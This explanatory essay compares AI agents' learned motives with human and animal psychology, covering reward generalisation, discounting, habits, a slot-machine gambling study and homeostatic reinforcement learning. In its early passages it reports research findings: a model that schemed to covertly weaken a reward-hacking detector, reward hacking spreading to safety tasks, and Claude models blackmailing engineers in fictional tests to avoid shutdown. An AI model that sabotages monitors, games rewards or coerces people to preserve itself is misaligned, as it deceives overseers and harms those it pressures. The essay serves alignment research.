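So far, the coding agent's motives have been hard to identify because every candidate fits its training, but testing it in new situations can help. Suppose training has taught an agent to write instructions for future maintainers, and someone then asks it to plan a household budget. If it points out a bill due next year, it may have acquired a general concern for later outcomes. If it ignores the bill but still writes careful instructions whenever it sees code, it has more likely learned a response tied to coding.

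Reward hacking sometimes carries over in this way. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to exploit coding tests also misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* describes a model with similar training that had to write instructions for a system meant to detect reward hacking. The model reasoned about how to weaken the system without being noticed, even though the system wouldn't be used on that episode.

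This directly challenges the idea that reward within an episode makes a model care only about that episode. But the evidence is weak, as the essay acknowledges, because researchers had deliberately set up the model to learn reward hacking. The model might also have been playing a character familiar from its training text, a cheat who protects other cheats, without any stable interest in future rewards.

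The same kind of training can also have narrower effects. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that a model in Anthropic's research pursued reward hacking when coding but behaved well in conversation. A motive can therefore apply to a whole class of tasks without applying to every task.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training older models on similar scenarios improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test to about zero and also improved their behaviour in a separate assessment. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like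 scenarios.

The models trained on similar scenarios seem to have learned how to respond to that kind of scenario. The models trained to give advice learned something broader, since they practised helping other people with decisions and then behaved better when making their own. What they learned might be a motive or a general picture of how a good adviser acts.

A disposition that carries over to new tasks may still fade if later training rewards only the task. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that chooses between completing its task and following a rule, according to how often each has been rewarded before. Suppose that following the rule was rewarded in 90 of 100 past cases, and completing the task in the other 10. If training then rewards only the task, it takes 80 more cases before the agent is equally likely to choose either. After 1,000 past cases in the same proportion, it takes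 800.

The agent starts to break the rule more often well before that point. In the example with 100 past cases, it would choose the task over the rule 36% of the time after 40 cases of task-only training, up from 10% at the start. Limited memory weakens the disposition further. If the agent remembers only its latest 100 cases, the two choices become equally likely after about 45 cases of task-only training, however much experience it had before. The researchers saw similar effects of memory in small neural networks, but they don't claim that language models learn the same way.

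## Where does the comparison with people break down?

Researchers have called language models anxious, helpless and addicted, much as one might call a coding agent impatient. Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for showing that such a state in a machine corresponds to the process behind the human one. The machine's history must have caused the change, a process shared with people must be the only explanation for it, and the results must fit one theory of the human process better than its rivals.

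Researchers can show that an experience caused a change more easily in a model than in a person, because they can copy the model exactly, put one copy through the experience and compare the two.

The other criteria are harder to meet. In a 2025 study, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that clinicians use to measure anxiety, and it scored in the range for little or no anxiety. When it read a story about an event such as a car accident or a military ambush before answering, its score rose into the high range. The score fell partway back after GPT-4 also read a relaxation text. GPT-4 may have been in a state that resembles anxiety, or it may have given the answers that its training text makes likely after such a story. Schulz and Scheuber call the second possibility extrapolation.

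Schulz and Scheuber test for extrapolation by having models from other developers, which take no part in the experiment, read the same texts and predict how a person would answer. If these models predict the result, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from extrapolation, because both would produce it. When Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study, all three forecasting models predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. The questionnaire therefore couldn't show whether GPT-4 had the state.

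Another model can't forecast a change that training has made to the weights, because it has no prompt to read. For such changes, Schulz and Scheuber would use the "told copy" from their devaluation test. This is a copy of the model from before the training, with the training examples, or a description of them, in its prompt. If the copy can use such descriptions in other tasks but doesn't change as the trained model did, the training did something that the description could not.

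As training went on, the agents that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned more often repeated recorded actions that no longer suited their task. This happened in most settings, which suggests that the training caused the change. A told copy here would be one of the models before fine-tuning, with the recorded attempts in its prompt. If its repetition increased in the same way, the behaviour would look less like a habit formed through practice and more like imitation of the examples.

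### Choosing between theories

Research on learned helplessness shows why rival theories matter. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Under another theory, passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and animals learn to suppress it when they have control. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

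Amat and colleagues tested the two theories against each other by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to end shocks. If helplessness is learned, these rats should not have become helpless, because turning the wheel worked. If control has to suppress passivity through that brain region, they should have become passive later. They did, which supported the second theory.

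Schulz and Scheuber looked for evidence of this quality in 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Eleven studies fully met the criterion on causes, and 25 partly met it. But no study of a machine trained on text included a test that ruled out extrapolation. In nine other cases, extrapolation could not have explained the results, either because the agent had never learned from text or because every condition used the same input.

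Only three of the 43 studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. One, on disorganised speech in psychosis, produced results that matched neither of the two theories it tested. Another compared theories of depression by counting symptoms instead of testing what each theory predicted.

The third, Schulz's own preprint on helplessness, compared pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. This is good evidence that having control changed the models, but without a copy that was only told about the experience, it doesn't rule out extrapolation.

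Two language models rated the studies in the audit, and no human coder checked their ratings. The forecast rule is strict, because it would reject a model that shared a human process but behaved exactly as other models predicted. Schulz and Scheuber accept that they will discard some true matches to avoid false ones.

### A chatbot at a slot machine

Gambling is a good test case because a gambler's actions have consequences within the experiment. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so every dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, and the best policy was not to play.

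In one version of the game every bet was $10, and in the other the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games per version, with the same 32 prompts used in both. With fixed bets, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose their own bets, the range was 5% to 72%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate. On average, it bet a total of $570 per game and lost $60, compared with $90 and $10 when bets were fixed.

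The models also tended to bet a larger share of their money after losing. This share rose by an average of 58% after a single loss, counting any falls as zero. When bets were fixed at $10, it rose by 10%, only because the same bet is a larger share of a smaller balance.

To find out which freedom mattered, the researchers gave Llama four different betting rules.

| Betting rule | Bet again after a first loss | Average rounds played | Went bankrupt |
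|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 18% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Llama chooses one amount, up to $70, and keeps it | 45% | 1.9 | 5% |
| Llama chooses each round, up to $70 | 100% | 15.9 | 85% |
| Llama chooses each round, up to $100 | 100% | 15.1 | 80% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy rises when a model can choose a new bet after losing. But part of the difference may come from the large fixed bet. After losing $70, Llama had $30 left and could only stop or bet all of it. In the main experiment, where fixed bets were $10, it bet again after a first loss in 94% of games. Llama seems willing to continue after a loss whenever it can make a small bet, which is enough to bankrupt it eventually in a losing game.

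Half of the 32 prompts included a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern. Schulz and Scheuber object that the hint describes the belief under study, and that the reasoning Lee and colleagues scored as an illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts. But the hint doesn't explain all of the betting. In a second gambling game without it, asking models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%.

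Extrapolation is harder to rule out. The prompt describes a casino and lists the player's wins and losses, and a model's training data includes many stories about gamblers who chase their losses. Lee and colleagues tried adding an example game in which the player raised the bets. The example clearly increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons, so they think imitation explains little. But that experiment tested whether models copy an example in the prompt, and the models could still be imitating stories from their training data. Nobody has published a forecast for this study.

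Some of the models may have failed to work out the odds. In one version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When the models could choose their own bets, this information cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 82% to 47% for Llama. Llama's remaining bankruptcies could reflect something like compulsion, or a small model's difficulty in acting on an instruction.

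The study shows that some older models gamble badly in ways that resemble problem gambling, and that they gamble worse when they can change their bets. It doesn't show steep discounting, because every bet was settled immediately. It doesn't show habit either, because nobody trained the models on the game and then made the money worthless. Lee and colleagues say explicitly that they use "addiction-like" to describe the behaviour, not to claim that the models crave anything.

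### No body to change what a reward is worth

The experiment in which salt-deprived rats approached a lever they had always avoided depended on a change in their bodies. Ordinary trained agents have no hunger or thirst that could change like this. Their designers decide what earns a reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that most reinforcement learning theories leave out the effect of bodily needs.

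Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show how to include them. An animal's drive is the distance between its internal state and the ideal state, and a reward is a reduction in that distance:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the ideal energy level is 10 and a meal adds 3. An animal at 4 moves from 6 below the ideal to 3 below, so the meal gives a reward of 3. An animal at 9 overshoots to 12, which takes it from 1 away to 2 away, and the same meal gives a reward of −1.

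This also gives a reason to discount other than the risk of losing a reward. If an animal starts 6 below its ideal level, getting back there earns a total of 6, whether it eats now or stays hungry for five steps first. With γ at 1, it has no reason to hurry. With γ at 0.9, eating now is worth 6 and eating later about 3.5, so discounting keeps the animal close to its ideal state. A language model has no body that would suffer while it waited, so this can't explain why one chooses money today.

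Because models have no bodily needs, experimenters also can't use the test that best separates craving from impatience. They can tell a model that it needs salt, but being told may not have the same effect as being deprived. In an experiment by Olsson and Phelps, people learned to fear a face by getting a shock after seeing it, watching someone else get one, or being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

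Language models and agents trained by reward alone have no body, but designers can give an agent one. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies as a by-product of meeting their internal needs. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same approach to eating. These agents would be better subjects for the salt experiment than a chatbot. It is still unclear what would count as enjoyment in them, since they have no equivalent of a rat licking its paws after tasting sugar.

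### Weights that stay fixed

A dopamine burst can change what an animal does the next day. A language model in ordinary use can change its behaviour during a conversation, but its weights stay the same, so we can't infer from the change that the model has formed a habit or become more sensitive to a cue.

Schulz and Scheuber recommend starting a new conversation with nothing carried over. If the behaviour disappears, it came from the text in the model's context, and if it remains, it is in the weights. The slot-machine players' response to a losing streak came from the context, since each new game began with a fresh balance and no history.

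The text an agent is given can make a behaviour look more lasting than it is. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that drift, or gradually abandon their original goal. Recent models that usually kept to their goal often drifted when the researchers started them from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Someone who saw only the later actions might think the model had acquired a new preference.

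Fixed weights also limit the comparison with dopamine. Xu and colleagues used the activity of their "dopamine neurons" to choose the best of four possible continuations after each paragraph of a mathematical answer. Average accuracy across three models was 72%, compared with 66% for random choices. The neurons carried useful information, but the researchers' program made the choices and the models learned nothing from them. The probe was also trained and tested only on paragraphs with a prediction error larger than 0.3, so we don't know whether the neurons track smaller errors.

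An agent trained by reward alone is closer to an animal while training continues, because its errors change its weights. Once developers freeze the weights, its errors no longer change them, as with a deployed language model. Long-term memory narrows the gap with animals a little. A model that reads its own notes at the start of each conversation can carry a behaviour forward, although deleting the notes would remove the behaviour.

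Continued learning would further narrow the gap between agents and people. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system for robots that adjusts during planning when its surroundings differ from those in training. If an agent kept updating its weights from the results of its actions, researchers could study how its habits form during use.

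### Steps instead of seconds

Turns, like tokens and paragraphs, have no fixed duration, so we can't say that an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn is more patient than a mouse whose dopamine cells average 0.56 per second. A factor of 0.95 per turn is about 0.975 per second if a turn takes two seconds, and about 0.9999 per second if it takes ten minutes.

A rat that chooses a larger, later reward has to wait for it, whereas a language model can answer "ten years" as quickly as "today" and doesn't go through the delay. Its answers are therefore poor evidence of how it would act if it had to wait.

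This difference also applies to agents trained by reward alone, though it matters less for a robot whose steps all last a tenth of a second. It also matters less for a language agent that runs for days, can check a clock and has to give up useful turns to wait. Memory helps only if the agent also faces real delays.

### Many copies and no single life

People have reason to discount future rewards partly because they may die before the rewards arrive. Training doesn't limit an agent to one life. When an attempt ends badly, the program starts another, often with several copies working on the same task in parallel. An agent's discounting therefore needn't be a response to mortality, even if its discount curve looks like a person's.

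Recklessness is also harder to interpret in a model than in a person. Someone who loses all their savings at a casino has to live with the loss, but a model that goes bankrupt in one game starts the next with $100 again and loses nothing outside the game.

Copies also make preference reversals harder to interpret. A woman who plans on Monday to wait for a larger reward but takes the smaller one on Friday has changed her mind, whereas two copies of a model may give different answers only because each sampled at random from the likely tokens. Even when Friday's copies consistently choose differently from Monday's, no single agent has made a plan and broken it unless something connects the copies.

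Long-term memory could provide that connection. An agent that remembers Monday's plan, and still has the resources it saved, can break the plan on Friday in much the same sense as a person can. Designers can also give an agent something to lose. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) uses agents with a "vulnerable" body, which makes it harder for them to look after themselves as their condition worsens.

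### No known habit circuit

Damage to a rat's dorsolateral striatum can restore its sensitivity to the value of an outcome. Researchers know of no part of a language model they could switch off for a similar effect, and Schulz and Scheuber note that current networks rarely have components that separate so cleanly. So if a model repeats an action that no longer fits its task, we can't conclude that a habit system has overruled a goal system.

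A single network could produce the repetition by linking familiar situations to "habitual next actions", as *EVOKE* (2026) calls them. Liu and colleagues suspect a similar shortcut. *EVOKE*'s remedy is to train the model on the same situation with different goals, so that the right action changes.

An agent's attraction to something may also come from associations it formed before the training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* suggests that an agent was drawn to useless keys because keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the agent didn't need to practise fetching keys in that task to be attracted to them.

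A signal that predicts a behaviour may not cause it. Lee and colleagues identified a pattern of activity that predicted how aggressively two models would bet, but adding it to the models' activity didn't change their bets. Adding a different pattern, built by comparing rounds with unusually bold and unusually cautious bets, did change them. Removing that pattern reduced the average share of the balance that the models bet by about 4 percentage points in one and 5 in the other. To identify a habit pathway, researchers would similarly need to show that intervening on it changes habitual behaviour, and also that the intervention leaves goal-directed actions intact.

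The problem also affects agents trained by reward alone, although small networks are easier to examine and some designers build in a separate habit component. Neither memory nor continued learning would solve it, and continued learning might make it harder because the relevant parts of the network could move.

### Preferences learned from text

Among learned agents, only language models are trained on what people write about impatience, habits and addiction. If a language model discounts hyperbolically, it may have picked up the pattern from that writing, so we can't conclude that learning from rewards produces it. An agent trained by reward alone would provide better evidence, if its designers hadn't built hyperbolic discounting into its training.

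The title of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) indicates that later training can move a model away from human patterns. A human-like preference in a finished model may therefore be left over from its training text rather than produced by its rewards. Memory wouldn't change where the preference came from. Continued learning from rewards might gradually weaken the text's influence, but the model would start with that influence.

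A model trained on human behavior doesn't necessarily act like people either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured how strongly people and models stuck with a goal when better ones became available. Higher scores meant more persistence. People averaged 3.2 and GPT-5 scored 4.6, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals so rarely that the researchers couldn't calculate a score. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored −1.7, so it tended to leave goals too readily.

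### How close are the matches?

The timing of rewards in training can affect how far ahead a language model plans. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a small model that researchers fine-tuned on a decision task. Its choices resembled those of an ideal planner when they rewarded only the final outcome, and those of a planner that looks one step ahead when they rewarded each step separately. The difference remained when they reworded the task. This result concerns planning within a task, so it doesn't show the model's preferences once the task is over.

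In the table, a strong match means the same calculation does the same job in both cases. A moderate match means a similar change in training or design has a similar effect, though perhaps for different reasons. A weak match is based mainly on resemblance.

| Finding in people or animals | Nearest machine counterpart | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine often behaves like a TD error and drives learning | Training methods that use a TD error to change a network | Strong if the TD account of dopamine is right, though designers wrote the formula into the machine |
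| Dopamine cells respond when a reward is better or worse than expected | The "dopamine neurons" that Xu and colleagues found in language models | Weak, because the signal doesn't change the weights |
| Dopamine cells have different discount factors | Agents that learn with several discount factors | Moderate, because the range helps simulated agents, but designers put it there |
| Dopamine cells become more sensitive to late rewards when rewards usually come late | The two ways of rewarding a model in *Agentic In-Context Learning* | Moderate for planning within a task |
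| Some people reverse their preference as a reward comes near | Hyperbolic curves in some language models' answers | Weak, because the answers depend on wording and order, and a curve isn't a change of mind |
| Rats keep working for worthless food after long training | The repeated actions that Liu and colleagues found after fine-tuning | Moderate, because repetition grew with training, but no outcome lost its value |
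| Salt-deprived rats approach a lever they used to avoid | Agents with built-in bodily needs | Moderate for agents designed this way, but ordinary language models have no counterpart |
| Wanting can separate from liking | None known | No match, because there is no separate measure of enjoyment |
| Some animals ignore punishment after long drug use | The slot-machine players of Lee and colleagues | Weak, because the losses cost the models nothing outside the game and extrapolation could explain the betting |
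| People with short-range dopamine signals save for old age | Agents rewarded one step at a time for actions that an overseer expects to be useful later | Moderate for far-sighted behaviour, weak for far-sighted motives |
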